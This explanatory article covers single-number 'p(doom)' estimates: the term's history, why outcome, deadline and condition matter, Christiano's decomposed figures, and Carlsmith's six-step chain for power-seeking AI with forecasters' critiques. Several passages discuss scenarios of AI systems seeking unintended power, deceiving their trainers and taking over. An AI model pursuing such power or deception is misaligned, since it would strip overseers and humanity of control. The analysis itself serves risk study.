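# How forecasters and alignment researchers responded to single-number estimates of AI doom

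## What a single-number doom estimate is and what a checkable forecast needs

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control, usually given as one percentage. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his above 99.9%. Some of that gap is disagreement about AI, but it is hard to tell how much because people who give the number often have different events in mind.

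"Doom" can mean at least three things. Extinction means that all humans die. Takeover means that AI systems end up governing the world, possibly with billions of people still living in it. Existential catastrophe means that humanity's future is permanently ruined, whether or not people survive. A contributor to *taboo p doom*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, blames the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of existential catastrophe for conflating these, since it covers both human extinction and the loss of most of what humanity might have achieved in space. The same contributor points out that "P(doom)" can sound like the probability that we are *doomed*, meaning that nothing can now prevent the bad outcome. Most people who use the term mean only that the outcome might happen.

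### Where the term came from

The earliest known user of the term "p(doom)" was a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on LessWrong about the end of the world in general, he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that some of them wanted attention. In 2010 he used the term to criticise the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was already warning about AI. He argued that an organisation that raises money to save the world is a poor source for an estimate of the danger.

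Nobody seems to have found a use of the term from the next eleven years. It appears again in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a long written exchange published by MIRI. On 6 November 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky were discussing whether programmers would be alarmed by the early warning of their AI system starting to manipulate people. Shah called that point "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". (A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main disagreement.) He did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask about it, so alignment researchers were probably already using it privately. It is still unclear whether their use traces back to Tyler or someone coined the term independently.

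The term "p(doom)" spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where, as an icebreaker, people gave their name and their p(doom). He took the term to mean the chance of human extinction soon, "say in the next hundred years". By the end of 2023 it had reached the US Senate. On 6 December Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a forum for senators and outside experts on what *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) called "the long-term risks of AI and preventing doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he began by asking every participant for their number. Some declined, and the others' answers varied widely. One participant found it "kind of surreal".

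Axios told its readers that p(doom) was the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) being disastrous for humanity. Marcus meant something different by the term. Its meaning was still unsettled in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and the term reached a much larger public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) then described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI to make weapons to systems that humans can no longer control.

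### What a percentage means when nobody can count cases

A p(doom) is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects an AI catastrophe given what that person knows. A weather service can check its 20% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days, but a p(doom) can't be checked this way because this century happens only once.

Such numbers can be understood as betting odds. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares them to a spectator's hunch that a team has a 20% chance of winning, or odds of 4 to 1 against. Someone who stakes £1 at those odds wins £4 one time in five and loses £1 four times in five, so the bet breaks even on average (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0). The hunch makes sense even if the two teams have never met. But it is only a hunch, and the explainer adds that people's figures may drift with whatever they are thinking about, without any new evidence. Readers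 therefore shouldn't infer much from a researcher's estimate changing from 15% in March to 20% in May.

Numbers still have one advantage over words: they can reveal large disagreements that a shared word would hide. Two people may both call themselves optimistic when one means a p(doom) below 1% and the other means a p(doom) below 20%.

Much of the trouble with p(doom) comes from conditions, and here some notation helps. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B happens:

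P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a storm front arrives tonight, and a 24% chance that it both arrives and brings rain tomorrow. The probability of rain given the front is 0.24 / 0.30, or 80%. A forecaster who says "80%" without mentioning the front misleads people, because they will take it as the overall chance of rain.

### Two people who both say 20%

Take two invented people, Ruth and Owen, who have each just said that their p(doom) is 20%.

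Ruth means that AI will have killed every human by the end of 2035. She attaches no condition. Owen means that AI systems will have taken over by 2100, *if* somebody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) before then. He thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build it by then, and he sees no route to a takeover without it.

We can compare their estimates by calculating Owen's probability for Ruth's event. His unconditional probability of a takeover by 2100 is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. He thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, so his probability of extinction from a takeover is 2.5%. He expects only a fifth of those extinctions to happen by 2035, which leaves 0.5%. Ruth's probability is forty times his, though in conversation they would have seemed to agree.

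A p(doom) must specify an outcome, a deadline and a condition before anyone else can interpret it. In practice, people use the term in different ways. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists readings that include the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives if it does, and that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives if it does. King thinks this ambiguity is harmful enough that people trying to reduce the risk should stop using the term.

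Some evidence suggests that these differences matter among serious forecasters too. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of people who were very worried about AI and people who were not. For 2100, the worried group's estimate of the risk was 250 times that of the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Because both the outcome and the deadline changed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Still, a reader who saw only the figures for 2100 would wrongly conclude that the sceptics thought AI was more or less safe.

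People who give a single number most often leave out their assumption about how humans will respond to the risk. One forecaster may give a low number because they expect governments and companies to become alarmed and slow down, and a listener may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. Another may give a high number because they assume nobody will change course. Neither has made an error of probability, but each has left out the assumption that a decision-maker would most want to know.

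A person can also give two different estimates for the same event. Their *inside view* is what their own model of the problem implies, and their *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after allowing for error and for other people's opinions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, gave over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% all things considered. Both figures are honest, but a journalist with room for only one has to choose between them.

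### An objective measure, a deadline and a score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career on the old problem of vague predictions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives a made-up example: the economy of Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis. This sounds authoritative, but it doesn't specify what counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends, so the expert who makes it can never be wrong. Tetlock's remedies were to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline.

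Forecasters now write both into *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. "Will it rain tomorrow?" is ambiguous if a light drizzle falls on only one side of town. "Will the gauge at the airport record at least 1 millimetre between midnight and midnight, according to the weather service's published table?" leaves little room for dispute. Tetlock and his colleagues used questions of this kind to run forecasting tournaments. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that these tournaments showed ordinary people could match or perhaps beat experts in some domains. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of high accuracy on questions that have resolved.

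Writing such a rule for AI is harder, though not hopeless. Karger's institute has defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least one person in ten worldwide within five years, which a demographer could check. It also defined "powerful AI systems" as ones that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The worried group and the sceptics both put the chance of such systems existing by 2100 at around 90%, but Karger admits that they may have been picturing quite different machines.

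Once questions resolve, a *scoring rule* can grade the forecasts. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For many forecasts, the score is the average of these squared differences. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

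Say a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. One day tells us very little, so imagine ten days, on seven of which it rains, and three forecasters who each repeat the same number every morning:

| Forecast every day | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average over 7 wet and 3 dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
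| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90% was on the right side of the question seven days out of ten, but scored no better than the one who said 50%, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*, they should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Their announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when they announce what they believe. A tournament forecaster who wants a good average score therefore has no reason to exaggerate for effect or to adjust a number to seem respectable. Someone giving a p(doom) on a podcast doesn't have this incentive to report what they believe.

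Tetlock's remedies are hard to apply to extinction. Harford writes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for a prediction that everyone will die. If the prediction comes true, nobody is left to score it. If the deadline passes without extinction, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001, but the result is only weak evidence against the first forecaster, who also gave survival a 90% chance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such figures in policy partly because they can't be checked. People can observe and count smaller disasters, however, and Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from them.

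### The responses, and what would count as a change

People dissatisfied with the bare percentage have responded in several ways. Some alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, published *decomposed estimates*, which give several component probabilities and the rule for combining them. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that anyone can check the figure. Forecasting groups set out to ask better-specified questions, with resolution criteria and dates. Many of these are *conditional questions*, in which the forecaster judges how likely one event is if another happens. Some prominent people have refused to give a number when asked.

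Any of these might be good advice that nobody takes. A response counts as changing public practice only if it visibly changes what researchers publish, what forecasting bodies ask, what journalists report or what official documents contain. A researcher who used to give one percentage and now publishes separate figures for extinction and takeover would count. So would a newspaper that starts printing the deadline next to the number, or a government report that adopts a forecasting question along with its resolution criteria. Praise for an essay or a private change of mind would not count.

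The change also has to come after the response and show some trace of it, such as a borrowed question or a citation, because AI has changed so much since 2023 that people had plenty of other reasons to talk about it differently. Schumer's forum in December 2023 gives a rough starting point for the comparison. Schumer, one of the most powerful legislators in the United States, went around the room asking for p(doom), and in Axios' account the question included no deadline and no condition on what governments or companies would do.

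## Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown of his own estimate

In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, both quoted in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). He put the chance of an AI takeover with "many, most humans dead" at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50-50. The estimates don't conflict because they are for different events, but listeners could easily hear them as rival answers to one question.

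His opinion carried some weight. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, credits him with pioneering reinforcement learning from human feedback while he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. The technique trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. By 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded.

Other people were already repeating his numbers loosely. In March, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gave his estimate as 10–20% in a list that followed a remark about the risk of human extinction. Then Hoffman announced the podcast to subscribers in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* and described the 10–20% as the chance that misaligned AI leads to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", without mentioning the takeover or the deaths.

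On 27 April Christiano published a short post called "My views on 'doom'", with separate figures for takeover, mass death and a ruined future. He explained underneath it that he had written it largely to avoid confusion, because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. He didn't name the podcast, but the *Bankless* interview had come out that week.

### The three totals

Christiano gave a total for each outcome and the components that add up to it:

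| Outcome | Total | Components | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, plus 7% by smarter AI that those systems build | None stated |
| Most humans die | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 10 years after powerful AI |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | 46% | 22% takeover, plus 9% mass death for other reasons, plus 15% some other way | 10 years after powerful AI |

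He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete, and "most humans die" to mean that more than half of all people are killed. The ten years start when somebody builds such AI, so finding his probability for a calendar date, such as 2050, also requires a forecast of when that will happen.

One commenter asked whether the figures assumed any effort to prevent the risk. Christiano replied that they were all-things-considered estimates, which accounted for people doing their best to prevent it.

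The 10–20% Christiano gave on the *Bankless* podcast corresponds to the 11% in his breakdown for most people dying in a takeover, and the 50-50 corresponds to the 46%. The 46% is much larger partly because he expected a great deal to happen in the decade after powerful AI, not all of it caused by the AI. Cuthbertson (2023) reported in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* that Christiano had also made this point on the podcast, saying that many troubles could look like AI problems simply because they would follow so soon after the arrival of AI.

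### Where the outcomes overlap

It would be a mistake to add the three totals together, because a takeover that quickly kills most people counts towards all of them. Some subtraction turns his figures into five outcomes that don't overlap:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years because of it | 11% |
| AI takes over but does not kill most humans within ten years | 11% |
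| No takeover, but most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| No takeover and no mass death, but humanity ruins its future some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The chance of a takeover, mass death, or both is 31%, the sum of the top three rows. Adding the two totals and subtracting the overlap gives the same answer (22 + 20 − 11 = 31).

In 26 of the 46 percentage points, most people are still alive after ten years, so a reader who took "50% chance of doom" to mean that most people die would have been wrong about more than half of it. Takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the 46%. One commenter, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%, and now decided that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed. The commenter also wondered what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" no longer seemed to fit.

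Christiano's last 15% covers a mix of outcomes, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology changes very fast. A commenter noted that this risk was roughly as large as the risk of takeover but had received far less attention, so it might be a good thing to work on. The objection was that the risk would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour, so it would be harder to influence now.

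The sum for a ruined future also assumes that the 9% probability of mass death covers only worlds without a takeover. Otherwise, a war that killed most people and then let AI systems take over would count twice. Christiano called this 9% "additional extinction probability" in one place and the probability of most humans dying in another. When a commenter asked about the wording, he said he had been imprecise and had assumed that the two probabilities were close.

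### Does a takeover kill most people?

It is tempting to divide the 11% for death by takeover by the 22% for takeover and conclude that half of takeovers kill most of humanity. One commenter spotted the problem. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% includes takeovers "some day further down the line". Suppose there is a further 3% chance that a takeover kills most people after the ten years are up. Then:

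P(most humans die because of it | takeover) = (11% + 3%) / 22% = 64%

The 3% was only an illustration. Christiano's figures are consistent with any conditional probability from 50% to 100%. Replying to a similar question, he said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. His reply reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, since people could still die some years after losing control.

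The reverse calculation is safer because both of its figures have the same deadline. If most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, the probability that a takeover was the cause is 11% / 20%, or 55%.

Extinction is a special case of most people dying, so Christiano's probability of extinction by takeover within the ten years can't be more than 11%, but it could be a good deal less. He thought human survival after a takeover would depend mainly on the AI systems caring about humans at least a little, and he saw several plausible reasons why they might. He added that it matters whether the chance of everyone literally dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, though not very much to his own priorities.

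About two years later, another commenter used the breakdown to question the numbers given by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin had put p(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at at least 9%, which together imply at least a 75% chance of extinction by 2050 if doom happens. The matching figure for Christiano can be no higher than 20/46, or 43%. The commenter guessed that it was below 30%, since mass death need not mean extinction and powerful AI might not arrive until the 2040s. Nobody had asked either man for this conditional probability, but the commenter could compare them on it because each had given more than one percentage.

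### Half a significant figure

Christiano wrote that readers should treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". Rounding 22% to one significant figure gives 20%, so he was joking that even the first digit is doubtful. For the same belief, he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. A commenter suggested publishing his usual range and its average instead of that day's number, which seems a sensible improvement.

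Christiano didn't recommend deferring to any of his estimates, including the 15% for takeover by human-built AI, the only one closely related to his job. On everything else, he called himself "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing".

If his estimate for one event can double overnight, the difference between his 22% for takeover and his 20% for mass death is not meaningful. The arithmetic about deadlines also seems too precise, since his estimate could move to either 50% or 64% within a day. His numbers still support a rough ordering, in which a ruined future is about twice as likely as a takeover, and a takeover is about as likely as mass death. That ordering is enough to correct anyone who took "50-50" to mean a 50% chance of extinction.

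### 50% against 95%

The longest exchange under the post was about how humans would respond. A commenter proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of doom if nobody intervenes effectively and the probability that governments, companies and society react well enough to prevent it. The commenter put the first at 95% or more, because building transformative AI seems somewhat easier than aligning it, but found the second much harder to estimate and declined to give a firm number. The commenter considered the response to COVID discouraging and the reaction to recent calls for a pause in AI development slightly encouraging.

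Christiano answered with about 50%, then corrected what the number covered. It was his probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, and should be compared with his 15% estimate. If people never made any effort, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He thought companies might well solve the problem without any new policy, because they want a good product or because their staff are moderately worried.

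But the two of them had not conditioned on the same thing. Christiano's condition was that nobody tries, while the commenter clarified that the 95% applied to worlds where people might try a great deal but whatever they try is insufficient. Doom is likely in those worlds almost by definition, since only luck can prevent it. Christiano had already called "no intervention" a serious ambiguity, but he thought the gap between 50% and 95% also reflected a real disagreement. He had "very little idea" how hard takeover would be to avoid, and little sympathy for anyone confident either way. He suggested that someone who was sure the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

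This is probably the most useful part of the thread, because it ends in a question that research could help answer. Christiano said he was unsure, among other things, whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people training them, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI will do before it can take over.

### Similar numbers from a different sketch

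Another commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied with a deliberately basic estimate. He thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over, assuming one of the two happened. He gave misuse of AI, for example to make weapons, a 10% chance of being existentially bad. He reserved 33% for what he called Knightian uncertainty, meaning the chance that events would fit none of his categories. His results were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a good outcome and 33% for "???".

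He didn't spell out the arithmetic, but the numbers work if he set the 33% aside first and applied the rest to the remaining 67%:

- takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24%
- doom: 24% + (0.67 × 0.1) = 31%
- good outcome: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36%

Without the 33% for the unknown, his probability of doom would be 0.31 / 0.67, which is 46%, the same as Christiano's.

Ngo (if it was Ngo) guessed that the resemblance mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain" (credences are degrees of belief), and he did not take it as confirmation. He had a point, since he was writing directly beneath Christiano's figures, with a model of three or four inputs, and two people who are both very unsure will often give estimates between 20% and 50% whatever their reasons.

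But the components were less alike than the totals. Catastrophes without a takeover made up 24 of Christiano's 46 percentage points and only about 7 of Ngo's 31. Ngo said he was more sceptical of these because he thought the world was really robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Comparing 22% with 24% would not have revealed this disagreement. The exchange therefore gives some reason to distrust the numbers, and also to publish their components.

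Christiano largely accepted the criticism. He replied that his credences added little beyond quantifying a basic stance, which he could also put in words. He thought takeover could really happen. He said the world will be changing fast by the time powerful AI exists, so a lot will happen in the following ten years. He also considered the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures. Ngo agreed with all of this.

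### What journalists and Wikipedia did with it

Soon after the breakdown appeared, one forum reader put its overlapping figures into a spreadsheet, and Michael Trazzi drew them as a flow diagram. On 7 May, Young (2023) published Trazzi's diagram and his own interactive version in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, warning that some of the flows in Trazzi's diagram might be guesses.

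On 3 May, six days after Christiano published the post, the *Independent* and *Fortune* both reported on his earlier podcast interview without mentioning the breakdown. Cuthbertson's headline in the *Independent* gave a 50% chance of "doom", while Bove's in *Fortune* gave a 10–20% chance of takeover with many or most humans dead. Bove's article included both numbers, but someone who read only the two headlines would have thought one was wrong.

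The 50% figure was still circulating in April 2024, when the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) said he had once predicted a 50% chance of doom for humanity. Ars Technica, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called him "known for predicting" it. Ars Technica then quoted words that almost exactly match a Business Insider headline from a year earlier, *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023). By then the number had become a reason to doubt him, and Ars Technica reported fears that appointing an "AI doomer" might encourage unscientific thinking at the agency. Christiano's own post, which advised readers not to defer to him, would have been a fairer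 basis for judging that risk.

Wikipedia's "P(doom)" article still listed Christiano at 50% in November 2026. The figure is dated 3 May 2023 and cites Cuthbertson's article, so it comes from the podcast. A footnote outside the table gives his breakdown as roughly 50% for an irreversibly ruined future and roughly 20% each for extinction and takeover, "partly overlapping". It links to the post, and an editor last checked the link in October 2026. The footnote misreports one figure, since Christiano's 20% was for most humans dying, not for extinction.

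### "High risk" within three years

By 2026 Christiano was more worried about the near future. In September he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence.

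He then defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and are in control, and one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

Christiano said it was hard to define "high" risk, but he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development and make the real risk lower, though he thought it would remain "exceptionally high" even then. This estimate specified an outcome, a deadline and a condition, none of which a listener could have learned from "50-50 chance of doom" in 2023.

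Some coverage omitted or changed parts of this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted the "high risk" without the coin flip. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, led with a more personal line from the lecture and gave no percentage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted the coin flip with its condition, but opened by applying it to "the next year or so", a third of the time Christiano had allowed.

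Christiano gave a one-year figure soon afterwards, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says that the risk of takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go full speed without precautions. He is giving an order of magnitude, much in the spirit of half a significant figure. Constantin (2026) quoted the statement in full but simplified it in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

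The closest earlier figure to the coin flip is the 50% that Christiano gave in the comments for takeover if nobody tried to avoid it. The probability has hardly moved since then, but it now applies to the next three years. The 10% is more comparable to the 22% of 2023, because both allow for some efforts at prevention. If his total were still 22%, nearly half of it would fall within the next twelve months. He told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay further out, so his total has probably risen.

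## Joe Carlsmith's chain of conditional steps and its imitators

Christiano could add up his components because they were different ways for the future to go wrong. Another method is to take one disaster, list the steps that must all happen for it to occur, and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of such steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

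Carlsmith considers a disaster in which AI systems seek power nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control to them by 2070. He worries about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

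| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
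| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which steps' probabilities he had changed.

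Each number summarizes a long argument. Carlsmith settled on 40% for the third step. He expected it to be very hard to build an AI system that would never seek power in any situation, because developers train systems to behave well by some measure without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems in advance unless the system was actively deceiving them.

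Carlsmith's total covers fewer scenarios than most people's p(doom), since it excludes people misusing AI and any catastrophe that doesn't involve AI systems seeking power. He also didn't think he had worded the steps precisely enough for a prediction market. The fourth step comes closest because it includes a dollar figure (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), but someone would still have to judge whether the AI was seeking power.

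### Ten percentage points at a time

Here is what happens to the 5.1% when one step moves by ten percentage points and the others stay put:

| Step changed | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 (80%) | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 (65%) | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 (40%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6 (95%) | 4.6% | 5.4% (raised to 100%) |
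| All six together | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A small change to any one step has little effect on the total, though it matters most for the steps with the lowest probabilities, because ten points is a larger fraction of 40% than of 80%. But someone slightly more pessimistic about every step gets a total eight times that of someone slightly more optimistic. A small increase in Carlsmith's overall pessimism would be enough to move his estimate from 5% to his later figure of more than 10%.

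Carlsmith said his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low-end and high-end values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Twelve reviewers, from 0.00002% to over 77%

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The twelve published totals range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Their median is just under 3% and their mean is about 17%.

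The individual steps show where the wide gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's totals comes from. Thorstad gave 75% for the first step, higher than Carlsmith's figure. Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because he gave 0.1% for the third step and 0.5% for the fifth. With Carlsmith's 40% for both steps, it would be 0.7%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) gave an overall estimate of 0.5%. Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for steps two, three and four. He thought APS systems would take longer to arrive, but said he disagreed mainly about the last two steps. He argued that a misaligned system would emerge in a world full of other advanced AI, and that competition already keeps powerful agents with bad aims in check, citing China and Amazon as examples. He therefore thought disaster would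 require something more specific, such as many systems deceiving people in the same way for years, or one system improving so suddenly that nobody could respond.

Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold each other in check and still leave humans with nothing. People compete constantly and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole. He argued that competition protects people only if they and the tools they can control stay competitive with the misaligned systems. Carlsmith thought this was probably where he and Aschenbrenner really differed, and Aschenbrenner said that research on mass deception and sudden improvement could substantially change his estimate. They could not have learned either of these things just by exchanging their estimates of 5% and 0.5%.

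Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members have strong records on resolved questions, discussed the report section by section over several weeks. Most of the forecasters who contributed to the group's own AI risk estimates had at least read it. The group acknowledged that it leaned slightly towards effective altruism, the movement in which much of the worry about AI risk developed, because it had recruited some members through social connections.

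### What the superforecasters made of it

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with AI expertise and eleven without, did so in September 2022, each working alone. Their overall estimates had a median of 0.3% and ranged from zero to 15%, except for one person who answered "20% or around 0%".

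They then argued with each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reported the medians:

| Step | Superforecasters | Their chance of getting this far | Carlsmith's chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 80% | 80% | 65% |
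| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Halfway down the table, the superforecasters are twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith. They nearly agree with him on the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2070, but their estimates diverge by a factor of ten at the fifth step because the superforecasters were confident that people would recover from such a disaster and Carlsmith was not.

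Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed about the sixth step, which he considered largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record is not much help. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would still have been only 0.5%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far a record on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2070, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He conceded that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried.

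### Do long chains push the answer down?

When asked directly for the chance that all six steps would happen, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This looks like the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's name for how breaking an event into many stages can make it seem less likely than it is.

One source of error is estimating a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps happened. If two events each have a 40% chance, but the first would raise the chance of the second to 80%, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Someone who forgets the link will multiply 0.4 by 0.4 and get 16%, half the correct figure.

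People also dislike writing down numbers close to 100%. If someone is really 98% sure of each of six steps, the combined probability should be 89%. If they write 90% for each step instead, they get 53%, and each additional step lowers the result further.

Finally, the disaster might happen in another way. For example, a company could deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or somebody could build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive.

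Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned, but objected that its chain ran in the wrong direction, because he thought survival required many things to go right while disaster could come in many ways. His own estimate was 77%, the product of 85% for APS systems arriving, 95% for alignment being difficult, and 95% for catastrophe after that. He doubted that early accidents would save anyone, because only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to cause a frightening disaster and still weak enough for people to stop. He didn't expect governments and companies to respond well even if they got such a warning.

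The estimate depends on whether the chain ends in survival or disaster. If survival needs six things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. If the chain instead lists six things that must go wrong for disaster to happen, the same conditional probabilities give a 26% chance of disaster. People who are reluctant to write extreme numbers will therefore tend to find whichever outcome they put at the end of the chain unlikely.

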